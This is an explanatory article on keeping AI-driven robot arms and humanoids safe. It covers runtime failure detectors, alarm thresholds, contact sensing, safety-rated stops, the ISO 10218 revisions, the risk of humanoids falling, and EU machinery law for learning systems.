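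Some methods that use barrier mathematics in this way do not prevent collisions. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) guides generation so that each new chunk fits the actions already under way. Its barrier measures the mismatch between two chunks and contains no information about obstacles. If the old chunk leads into the glass, the guidance favours a new chunk that starts the same way.

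English's correction also happens only while the model generates a chunk, so it cannot respond to a hand that appears partway through one. A robot that works near people would still need a faster check on every command, such as the braking test by Römer and colleagues. In principle, a robot could use both. The correction would plan a route around the milk carton, and the braking test would stop the arm when someone reaches across that route.

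## Can a failure be detected in time to stop it?

Unlike a safety filter, which needs the locations of obstacles, a failure detector can work without a map because it only monitors for signs that something is going wrong. When it detects one, it raises an alarm, and the robot can stop, back away or signal a person for help.

As the arm sets the cup down beside the glass, a detector could check for abnormal commands, such as a target that jumps back and forth, and raise the alarm before the motors respond. It could also check for signs that the task is going wrong, such as the cup slipping out of the gripper, but these may take seconds to become clear. Or it could check for contact, but by then the cup is already touching the glass. If the VLA moves the cup smoothly into the glass, contact may be the only sign of the error.

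### Abnormal commands

The simplest detector uses only the numbers the model outputs. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested how well these numbers predict failure in 450 simulated runs, using monitoring software called SafeContract. Two models, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. VQ-BeT picks actions from a learned list of codes, while Diffusion Policy refines continuous actions from noise. A third, ACT, outputs continuous actions in chunks. It controlled a two-armed robot with 14 joints that had to transfer a cube. Gupta calls all three models VLAs, but they take no instructions in words and are much smaller than a model such as π0.5.

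For each run, the software measured how often the commands changed direction, how abruptly the acceleration changed (the jerk) and how often a command exceeded a speed limit. Gupta then calculated each measure's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher value than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 1 means every failed run scores above every successful run, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures come from subsets of 100 runs for the block task and 50 for the cube task.

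| Measure | VQ-BeT (codes) | ACT (continuous chunks) | Diffusion Policy (refined from noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Direction reversals predicted failure for all three models, probably because a policy that is not making progress tends to move back and forth. Jerk predicted failure well only for VQ-BeT, whose commands jump when it switches between codes. Diffusion Policy smooths out such jumps, and it more often failed by moving smoothly and then stalling. ACT controlled a different robot on a different task, so differences in its results may not come from the model's design.

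Checking speed is still useful because a slower arm hits less hard, and the software can reduce any command that exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the robot is trying to do. But a fast command is not necessarily wrong. With Diffusion Policy, successful runs often included larger movements, so they broke the speed limit slightly more often than failed runs. ACT failed in 38% of its runs, mostly through wrong commands at ordinary speeds. Enforcing the limits lowered success by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, but all of these differences could be due to chance.

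These figures concern task failure, not injury, and Gupta did not count collisions or measure forces. Counting reversals can miss a dangerous motion, such as an arm driving the cup smoothly into the glass, and flag a harmless one, such as an arm hesitating in empty air. The study scored whole runs after they had ended, so it does not show how much warning the count would give before a failure. Some of the reversals may have come after the failure, as the robot kept trying until time ran out.

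### Tasks going wrong

A detector can also use the model's internal features. The one in *SAFE* (2025) uses the numbers in the VLA's last layer, just before the network turns them into actions. The researchers plotted these features for one VLA in simulation and found that failed runs of different tasks fell into the same region, so they trained a small network to convert the features into a failure score. The training data needs only one label per run, success or failure, and calculating the score takes less than a millisecond.

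A general-purpose robot will attempt tasks the detector was never tested on, so the researchers tested it both on the tasks used to train it and on new ones. In simulation, the average AUROC was 0.81 on the training tasks and 0.78 on new ones. On a physical Franka arm running π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, the AUROC was 0.87 on the training tasks but only 0.64 on new ones. That experiment covered 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs each. An AUROC of 0.64 means that when a successful run is paired with a failed one, the detector gives the successful run the higher failure score about a third of the time.

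*SAFE* measured warning time by having people watch videos of failed runs and mark when they would have intervened. In simulation, its detector often raised the alarm earlier than that. In one test, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, when the arm had hardly moved, so these alarms probably reflect a difficult scene or task rather than an error in the robot's actions. In the examples shown from the physical arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

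*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector that needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

FIPER measures how unfamiliar a scene is by passing the policy's image features through two networks. One has random, fixed weights, and the other is trained on data from successful runs to reproduce the first network's output. The two outputs nearly match in familiar scenes and diverge in new ones.

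To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the policy generate between 30 and 256 action chunks from the same observation. It divides the space around the hand into cells and calculates the entropy of the predicted hand positions, which measures how widely they scatter across the cells. Suppose half the chunks pass to the left of the glass and half to the right, with each group inside a single cell. The entropy is then only 1 bit. If the chunks scatter evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits. The variance could be the same in both cases, so it would not distinguish a choice between two good paths from high uncertainty about what to do.

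FIPER adds up each score over a recent stretch of the run, so a single odd image does not trigger it. Across three simulated and two physical tasks, it flagged 92% of failed runs, on average after 30% of the maximum run time. It also flagged about 35% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it did not flag, was 78%.

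The physical tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table, with 20 test runs each. FIPER caught every failure in both. It wrongly flagged about 30% of the successful rope runs and 7% of the successful chair runs.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER only on policies trained for a single task. Using it with a VLA would add delay, because the model would have to generate many chunks instead of one. In the *SAFE* tests, generating ten chunks instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

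### Setting the alarm threshold

Both detectors output a score, so someone has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from successful runs. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Run the robot until it has completed the task M times, and note the highest score in each successful run.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, δ.
3. Sort the M highest scores from low to high, and use number (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

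With 50 successful runs and a δ of 10%, this gives 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th score. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of setting off the alarm at any point, whatever the distribution of the scores. The amount of data limits how low δ can be. With 10 runs and a δ of 5%, the threshold would be the 11th score, but there are only 10, so 10 runs cannot support a 5% guarantee.

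The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. On tasks outside the calibration data, *SAFE*'s false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen level in three of five test settings.

FIPER performed best overall with a more sensitive threshold that has no such guarantee. Römer and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds and a version that raises an alarm when either score is too high.

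| Rule for the alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both scores high, threshold from conformal calibration | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Either score high, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 43% | 20% |

Earlier alarms come with more false alarms, and no rule does best on every measure. The conformal threshold in the second row still flagged 16% of successful runs, although the researchers set δ between 1% and 10%. They attribute false-alarm rates above δ to test scenes that differed from the calibration runs. The detection times also do not show how long the robot had left before any damage, because the tests recorded only whether the task eventually failed.

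### Checking an action before the robot executes it

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each action chunk before it reaches the robot. Its detector uses the camera images, instruction, joint readings and proposed chunk to estimate the probability that the chunk is valid. If the probability is too low, the VLA generates another chunk, up to a limit of five.

The researchers derived the training labels from a reinforcement-learning estimate of how much each chunk would advance the task, with a penalty for chunks shortly before a failure such as a collision or a dropped object. A "valid" chunk therefore seems likely to help, but has not necessarily been shown to avoid the glass.

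In simulation, the check raised an open model's average success on four groups of LIBERO tasks from 30.8% to 37.6%. Picking at random from several generated chunks brought no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the detector's choices. But the starting rate was far below that of the best open models.

If the detector rejects all five chunks, the robot executes the one with the best estimated progress. This keeps the task moving, but near a person, stopping would usually be safer.

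Each check took 184 milliseconds on average. The checks and the extra chunks together raised the computing time per decision from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds, so the arm acts on an even older image.

### Why most alarms can be false

On its test set, Pre-VLA's detector caught 98% of the invalid chunks and wrongly rejected 4.9% of the valid ones, but 28% of the chunks it rejected were valid. These figures imply that about 11% of the test chunks were invalid, although Sun and colleagues give the share as 20%. If invalid chunks were rarer and the detector's rates of catching invalid chunks and rejecting valid ones stayed the same, a larger share of its rejections would be wrong. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 chunks.

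| Share of chunks that are invalid | Invalid chunks rejected | Valid chunks rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 1,117 | 435 | 72% |
| 5% | 490 | 466 | 51% |
| 1% | 98 | 486 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 491 | 2% |

A robot that starts a new chunk every half second runs 7,200 chunks an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, it would reject about 350 valid chunks an hour, or nearly six a minute. This is tolerable if each alarm only makes the VLA try again, but the robot would be impractical if each alarm stopped the arm and called a technician.

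The same applies to whole runs. If a robot failed in 10 of 1,000 runs and FIPER performed as it did in its tests, FIPER would flag 9 of the failures and about 350 successful runs, so 97% of its alarms would be false. An operator who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms altogether.

Requiring two alarms in a row would help if the errors were independent. The false-alarm rate per pair of chunks would fall from 4.9% to 0.24%, while the detector would still catch 96% of failures that last for two chunks. But consecutive images look much alike, so the detector will often repeat an error on the next chunk. Waiting for the second chunk also delays the alarm by half a second.

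The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the job. Römer and colleagues suggest that early warnings may justify more false alarms in surgery than in a warehouse, where a misplaced object is often harmless and a person would have to check each alarm.

### Sensing contact through the motors

A robot can detect contact without a force sensor at its hand or a touch-sensitive skin. The usual method is a momentum observer, which *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (2025) credits to a 2003 paper by De Luca and Mattone. The observer compares the arm's actual momentum with the momentum it should have if nothing were touching it. For a single joint, the difference, called the residual, is:

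residual = K × [momentum now − momentum at the start − sum over time of (motor torque − known loads + residual)]

The momentum is the joint's speed multiplied by its moment of inertia. The motor torque comes from the motor current or from a sensor in the joint, and the known loads are mainly gravity and friction. The method does not need the joint's acceleration, which is hard to measure cleanly.

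If nothing touches the arm and the model is perfect, the residual stays at zero. If the cup hits the glass, the joint gains less momentum than the motor torque should have given it, and the residual moves towards the torque the glass exerts. In an arm with several joints, the pattern of residuals also helps locate the contact. According to *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018), only the joints between the base and the point of contact register it. If someone bumps the forearm, the shoulder and elbow residuals rise while the wrist residuals stay near zero.

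The gain K determines how quickly the residual responds. With a K of 50 per second, the residual reaches 63% of a sudden change in contact torque in 20 milliseconds. If the torque jumps to twice the alarm threshold, the residual crosses the threshold after about 14 milliseconds. A K of 200 would cut this to 3.5 milliseconds, but a higher gain also amplifies noise, which in extreme cases leads to false contact detections. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes this trade-off and proposes adding motion sensors to reduce it.

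In practice, the residual is never zero. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) explains that measurement noise and errors in the arm's model produce a residual even when nothing touches the robot. Engineers therefore record the residual during a long stretch of movement without contact and set the threshold above the recorded values. The model's error determines the lightest contact the robot can detect reliably.

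Suppose the arm holds a 0.4 kg cup that nobody has weighed, 0.6 m from the shoulder joint. The missing weight adds 2.4 newton-metres to the residual. If friction and other errors add up to 3 more, the threshold must be above 5.4 newton-metres. When these errors are small, a push on the cup must reach 9 N to set off the alarm. A push on the upper arm, 0.2 m from the joint, must reach 27 N because it has less leverage.

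This may be enough to limit the force on a person's hand, but it will not keep the glass from tipping over. A 300 g glass with a base 6 cm wide tips over if something pushes it with about 0.7 N at a height of 12 cm. The utility knife in the earlier example also cut paper with less than 9 N.

Other forces can look like a collision. The observer cannot distinguish the cup's intended contact with the table from an accident unless the software signals that contact is expected. On a walking robot, the ground pushes on the feet all the time. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) therefore describes a method meant to separate the force of a collision from all other disturbances before estimating its size.

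### How far the arm moves before it reacts

An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 mm during a 50-millisecond detection delay, before it begins to brake. If it then slows down at 5 m/s², it needs another 25 mm to stop.

A detector that watches the commands or the task has to raise its alarm while the robot still has room to stop. With the cup 2 cm from the glass, this arm would hit the glass even if it began braking immediately. Slowed to 0.3 m/s, it needs only 9 mm to brake, which leaves 11 mm, or at most 37 milliseconds, for detection and reaction together. A check that takes 184 milliseconds is too slow unless it finishes before the movement begins.

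Contact detection can begin only once the robot has touched something, so any delay in responding increases the force. If the arm's target keeps moving at 0.5 m/s for 50 milliseconds after the cup has trapped a hand against the table, the target moves 25 mm deeper. An arm with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m then presses about 75 N harder, and one with a stiffness of 500 N/m about 12.5 N harder.

### Reacting without clamping

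Stopping is not always the best reaction to a contact. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that the built-in monitors of many collaborative arms lock the brakes when a limit is exceeded. If the arm has trapped someone's hand, the locked brakes keep it trapped. In the contact model used for the ISO limits, compressing a hand by 2 mm takes 150 N, and most of that force would remain until someone released the arm.

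Their software is designed to react before the built-in monitors do. It checks the position, speed and torque of every joint, and the estimated force at the hand, 1,000 times a second. If a value crosses a threshold, the software switches to one of several reflexes. The arm can hold still, give way in the direction of the push, pull back from it, or float, with the motors only cancelling gravity so that a person can push the arm aside.

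The standard version of the robot software framework ROS 2 switches controllers slowly because it shuts down one before starting the next. This took about 210 milliseconds on average, during which an arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 105 mm. Škerlj and Haddadin prepare all the controllers in advance, so the switch only changes which one is active. It took 0.01 milliseconds on average and less than 0.1 milliseconds in the worst of 100 trials. An earlier version took 1.8 milliseconds, during which the arm would move less than 1 mm, so most of the practical benefit comes from avoiding the shutdown.

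In 30 trials on a Franka arm, the hand ran into a rigid surface at 0.09 to 0.26 m/s, and the software switched the arm to floating once the estimated force exceeded 15 N. Relieving the force took 0.122 seconds on average, and the arm's built-in stops never triggered. In another test, the arm moved one joint at a time towards the end of its range. The reflex started 0.2 radian before the limit, and the joints stopped within 0.08 radian on average.

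The peak force in the contact trials was still well above 15 N because a reflex cannot soften the initial impact, which lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds, and can only shorten the squeeze that follows. The trials also did not include locked brakes or a person's hand for comparison, so the advantage for someone who is trapped is inferred from the mechanics of clamping, not measured.

Floating also has drawbacks. If the software does not account for the cup's weight, the arm sinks under it and keeps pressing down with about 4 N. Another available reflex, pulling the hand back 9 cm without tilting it, would keep a full cup upright but could push the arm into something behind it. Engineers have to choose the reflex and its thresholds for each application.

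## What protects people when the AI model and its filters are wrong?

Suppose the VLA swings the cup sideways at 2 m/s while someone is leaning over the table. The safety filter has lost track of the person and lets the command through, and the failure detector raises no alarm because the movement is smooth. On a modern industrial arm, a separate safety controller can still stop the movement. It compares measurements, such as joint angles, speeds and torques, with limits that an engineer set when installing the robot, and triggers a protective stop if any value exceeds its limit, regardless of what the VLA commands.

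Each of these protections is a safety-rated function, meaning that its makers built and tested it, independently of the AI model, to a stated reliability level under a safety standard. The most common ones limit the arm's speed, its force or the space it may enter, or keep it a minimum distance from people. A safety filter might steer the cup around the glass, but a safety-rated function usually just stops the arm.

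### Performance levels and redundancy

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that would keep it from stopping the robot when needed. The grades, called performance levels, run from a to e.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate |
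|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 year |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 years |

The times assume the robot runs day and night. A dangerous failure injures someone only if the robot also makes a dangerous movement before anyone notices the fault.

Engineers often reach level d through redundancy. Two channels, each with its own sensor and processor, measure the same speed, and either one can stop the arm. If one sensor sticks at 0.1 m/s while the other reads 0.8 m/s, the mismatch also triggers a stop.

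The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, required both level d and this two-channel structure. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the 2025 edition also accepts level d without two channels if the function fails dangerously less than 4.43 times in 10 million hours, or less than once in about 258 years. A single channel that tests itself automatically can meet this requirement.

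A function that depends on several parts is usually only as reliable as its weakest part. In an example from Ferraro and colleagues, a protective stop must halt both an arm rated at level b and a gripper rated at level c. Unless the engineer knows the exact failure rates, the whole function can be rated no higher than b, the lower of the two levels.

### Why a research filter does not normally qualify

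The filters described earlier typically run on an ordinary computer and use ordinary cameras. Neither has a performance level, so the whole system can't have one either, even if the barrier-function solver is flawless. If the computer freezes, the filter stops working too, whereas a safety-rated design must stop the arm when that happens.

The failure rates in the table cover hardware faults, but a neural network can overlook a person in an image even when every component is working normally. Safety standards require engineers to specify what software must do and then check it against that specification, but nobody can write such a specification for every image a camera might take.

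To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a network has fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, a developer would need about 6.8 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That would take 1,000 robots running day and night about nine months, and retraining the network could invalidate the result.

A research filter is still useful because it can prevent many collisions that a safety-rated function doesn't cover. But engineers can't include it when they calculate how well the robot protects people.

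### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors at once. On most arms, mechanical brakes then stop the joints.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to slow the arm down, then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** also uses the motors to slow the arm down, but leaves the power on so that they can hold it still.

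A category 1 stop can keep the arm on its planned path while it slows. In a category 0 stop, the joints may come to rest at different times, so the cup can swing off the path and into the glass. A category 2 stop allows the quickest restart, but it leaves the motors powered, so they could still move the arm. The EU's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) therefore requires the machine to monitor and maintain any stop that leaves the power on.

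The regulation also treats the emergency stop button as a backup for other protections, not a substitute for them. A person needs time to notice the danger and reach the button, and an arm moving at 1 m/s covers 50 cm in half a second.

Even a reliable stop can be the wrong response, for instance when locked brakes keep someone's hand trapped.

### What changed in ISO 10218

ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the program. New editions of both parts appeared in February 2025. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says the revision took nearly eight years.

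Much of the revision spells out what the old text only implied. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, writes that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. She works for Universal Robots and leads the committee behind the standard. She expects the old edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027 and says every manufacturer has gaps to close before then.

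Part 2 also assigns a default performance level to each safety function. IBF Solutions gives these examples:

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions | c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that the protective devices control | d |
| Enabling function | Makes a protective stop, for instance when an operator lets go of a hand-held switch | d |
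| Reduced speed | Limits speed to 250 mm/s or less | d |

A designer may choose a different level, but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

The new edition also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has at most 10 kg of moving parts and cannot exceed a speed of 250 mm/s or a force of 50 N. These limits must come from the hardware, so limiting a stronger arm in software does not make it Class I. Every other robot is Class II. Safety functions on a Class I robot need only level b, which a single channel without monitoring can reach. Ferraro and colleagues point out that mobile robots will mostly fall into Class II, because a moving base counts toward the 10 kg limit.

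A Class I robot is weak, but it can still cause harm with some tools. The standard's 50 N limit keeps the pressure at or below 100 N/cm² when the contact area is at least 0.5 cm². On the 1 by 5 mm screwdriver tip from the earlier example, the same force produces 1,000 N/cm², more than three times the highest limit for a hand. Whoever fits the tool therefore has to assess the whole application again.

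ISO 10218 now also includes ISO/TS 15066, the specification that sets contact limits for each body region. Most of that material went into Part 2, because whether people can safely share a space with a robot depends on the task as well as the arm. An arm that is safe near people when it holds a sponge may not be safe when it holds a knife. For this reason, Part 1 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot".

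The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, such as factories, warehouses and laboratories. Part 1 does not cover homes, healthcare robots or the hazards of a robot moving from place to place. A robot that sets down cups in a home kitchen needs other standards, even if it uses the same arm and VLA.

### Keeping a distance from people

Speed and separation monitoring aims to stop the robot before a person can reach it. A safety-rated sensor, such as a laser scanner, measures the distance to the nearest person, and the safety controller slows or stops the arm if that distance becomes too short. In words, the minimum distance is:

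distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + allowances

Safety calculations usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the robot is moving towards the person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it starts to brake.
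- The robot covers ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m while braking.

The total is 0.89 m, and the person's movement accounts for nearly three-quarters of it. Allowing for up to 0.1 m of combined error in the scanner's measurements and the robot's position raises the distance to 0.99 m. A scanner near the floor detects legs but not an outstretched arm, so the engineer might add another 0.85 m for reach, which makes 1.84 m.

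The next table shows how the distance changes with the robot's speed if it always brakes at the same rate.

| Robot's speed | Braking time | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.31 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.49 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.89 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.92 m |

If the robot relied on π0.5 to detect the person, the model's average reaction time of 0.47 seconds, measured earlier, would increase the distance at 1 m/s from 0.89 to 1.85 m. The model would also have to recognize the person and respond correctly every time.

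### What distance and low speed cost

An arm with a reach of 0.8 m needs a clear circle of about 22 m² to keep 1.84 m between people and the farthest point it can reach. In a crowded factory, people will often walk through that circle, and the arm has to slow down or stop each time.

Running slowly all the time shrinks the circle to about 13 m², but a 60 cm movement then takes 2.4 seconds at 0.25 m/s instead of 0.6 seconds at 1 m/s. Many tasks include gripping and waiting, which take the same time at either speed, so their output falls by less than the speed does.

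An installation can instead let the arm run fast while nobody is near and slow it down as someone approaches. If someone is within the slowdown distance 20% of the time, and the arm runs at a quarter of its full speed during that time, it loses about 15% of its output. At the shortest distances, contact is allowed, but the arm must move slowly enough to keep it below the limits for each body region. This second method is called power and force limiting.

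Mantis Robotics (2026), a manufacturer, says its MR-1 arm removes the compromise between safety and speed. The arm can move at up to 10 m/s without a fence and slows down when its built-in sensors detect something nearby. The testing company SGS Fimko certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all its safety features rated at performance level d. This shows that sensing people at close range can earn a safety rating, although Mantis does not say in its announcement whether any of the rated functions use a neural network. The arm's advantage depends on how often people come close enough to slow it down, and the announcement includes no figures for output in a busy workplace.

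### Harm within the limits

The cup can hit the glass without triggering any safety-rated function, because tipping over a glass takes far less force than the limits that protect people allow. Distance monitoring doesn't help either, because it is designed to detect people. That leaves the VLA and its filters to prevent this kind of damage.

Stopping can itself cause harm when the robot is carrying something. If the arm slows down at 5 m/s², the surface of the tea tilts towards about 27 degrees. In a cup 8 cm wide, the tea rises by 2 cm on one side, and sloshing can lift it further. A cup filled to within 2 cm of its rim may then spill hot tea over the person the stop was meant to protect.

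A gripper that opens when it loses power would also drop the cup. The Machinery Regulation requires that nothing a machine is holding falls or flies off, including during a power failure. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218 now also includes a normal stop, used for instance at the end of a shift, that must not accidentally release the load. These rules don't necessarily cover a cup that tilts without being dropped.

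The safety controller can also miss hazards from tools, because it monitors points that someone has defined in advance. Suppose it limits the speed of a point between the gripper's fingers, and the robot picks up a knife that extends 20 cm beyond that point. If the wrist turns at 2 radians per second around the monitored point, the controller measures a speed of zero while the tip of the knife moves at 0.4 m/s. The tip can also cross the edge of the permitted workspace while the gripper stays inside it. An engineer can enter the dimensions of each tool for a factory robot, which usually has a fixed set, but a general-purpose robot may pick up an object whose dimensions nobody has entered.

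Even contact within the limits can be harmful. A force that a healthy adult's hand tolerates might push a frail person off balance. The limits also do not cover heat, and a robot carrying a hot pan can burn someone with hardly any force.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot needs working motors and a working controller to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. A category 2 stop would let it stand still with the power on, but safety would then depend partly on the balance software, which would need its own performance level.

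A falling humanoid robot can do serious damage. If one that weighs 80 kg and stands 1.7 m tall falls like a stiff rod pivoting at its feet, from a lean of 5 degrees, its head hits the ground after about 1.2 seconds at about 7 m/s. It can hit anything within 1.7 m of its feet. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.9 m during the fall, so it could hit even someone who was 3.6 m away when the fall began. A real robot may bend, step or stretch out its arms, so these figures are only a rough guide.

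The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be stable enough not to fall over in use and, after a normal stop, to cut the energy supply to its motors. A standing humanoid can meet both requirements only if it first sits, kneels or leans on something that will hold it up without power. This may take too long in an emergency.

Manufacturers have tried several approaches, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in mid-2026. For example, Agility's humanoids in a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas enclosure. This protects people from a falling robot as well as from wrong arm movements, but it prevents them from working side by side with the robots, which was the aim.

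Neura Robotics designed its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, to collapse in a controlled way. Founder David Reger says that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, folds in on itself. A robot that drops straight down can hit people in a much smaller area than one that topples. But folding in the right direction may require other joints to keep working, and the report gives no test results.

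Other companies use wheels to keep robots from falling over when the power is cut. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which lowers the centre of mass and makes the robots much less likely to topple, although they can still hit someone with an arm.

Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that runs on its Blackwell chips. It is meant to interpret sensor data about possible hazards and stop the robot only when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, who leads Nvidia's work on robotics, says the safety software and the software that does the task need to exchange detailed information often. This could reduce unnecessary stops, for example if the safety software receives a message that the robot is about to touch a table. But if the safety software relies on such messages, a wrong one could also prevent a necessary stop. The announcement, as reported, does not explain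 how the system rules this out.

### A standard for balancing robots

ISO is working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, including two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, which means experts are still reviewing the text before a wider vote. A planned second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

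ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on an ISO safety standard for humanoid robots and aim to publish it around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the US trade association A3, told the outlet that the group defined the standard's scope by balance because the industry could not agree on what counts as a humanoid.

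Robots may leave their enclosures before the ISO standard for falls is ready. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects this to happen by about April 2028. Until the standard is finished, a manufacturer can apply parts of existing standards and carry out its own risk assessment.

The new standard will not cover homes or public places either. It also excludes robots whose travel an operator fully controls. It would therefore not have applied to the humanoid that kicked a boy at a tourist park in Xinjiang.

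### What EU law requires of safety functions that learn

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has special rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an outside body must assess these functions, so manufacturers can't certify them on their own.

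The rule applies to the part that provides the safety function. If a VLA only moves the cup and a conventional controller provides the protective stop, the VLA does not need this assessment merely because it uses machine learning. A neural network that detects people and triggers the stop could need it. The rest of the robot still has to meet the regulation's general requirements.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some degree of autonomy, the regulation also requires that:

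- the control system does not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space
- software-based safety systems can record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer keeps the data for one year
- people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The manufacturer has to set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot that learned to work faster by raising its own speed limit would break this rule.

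The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, says it is unclear whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after delivery or also those whose training has ended. Most machine-learning systems in use are of the second kind. If the term covers only the first kind, the special rules would not apply to a person detector with fixed weights, although it could miss someone just as easily as one that keeps learning.

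More detailed requirements will follow from an amendment that took effect in July 2026. It moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the transferred rules include Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents. These reports could provide some of the missing evidence on how often AI-controlled robots hurt people.

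ISO 10218 became a harmonised standard in September 2026, so a robot that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But IBF Solutions notes that the standard is listed under the old directive, which the regulation replaces in January 2027.

### Modular guardrails or better models

A better model could prevent harm that a protective stop cannot, for example by turning a knife's blade away from people, carrying a full cup more slowly or leaving more room around a glass. Koetsier reports a related argument from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who says that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something went wrong earlier in its decisions. He thinks trust should come from a developer's ability to learn from every failure, and that humanoid makers are about ten years behind self-driving car companies in building the systems for this.

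*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that better models alone will not keep people safe. Disasters are rare, so training data contains few examples of them, and a robot in an open environment will meet hazards that nobody anticipated. Safety training also cannot stop a wrong decision from reaching the motors once the model has made it. The paper concludes that every command should pass through a separate safety layer that the model cannot bypass.

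The reliability figures support this for hazards that a stop can handle. Suppose a model issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and an independent stop fails dangerously 4.43 times in 10 million hours. A dangerous command gets through only if the stop has already failed. If someone repairs each failure as soon as it is discovered, this can happen at most once in about 2.3 million hours on average. Without the stop, the model would have to be more than 2,000 times as reliable to match that.

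But the stop does nothing about hazards outside its limits, so Kim and colleagues propose two gates. A decision gate checks the plan, for instance whether the robot should carry a knife towards a child. An action gate checks each motor command against physical limits. Separate monitors supply both gates with risk estimates.

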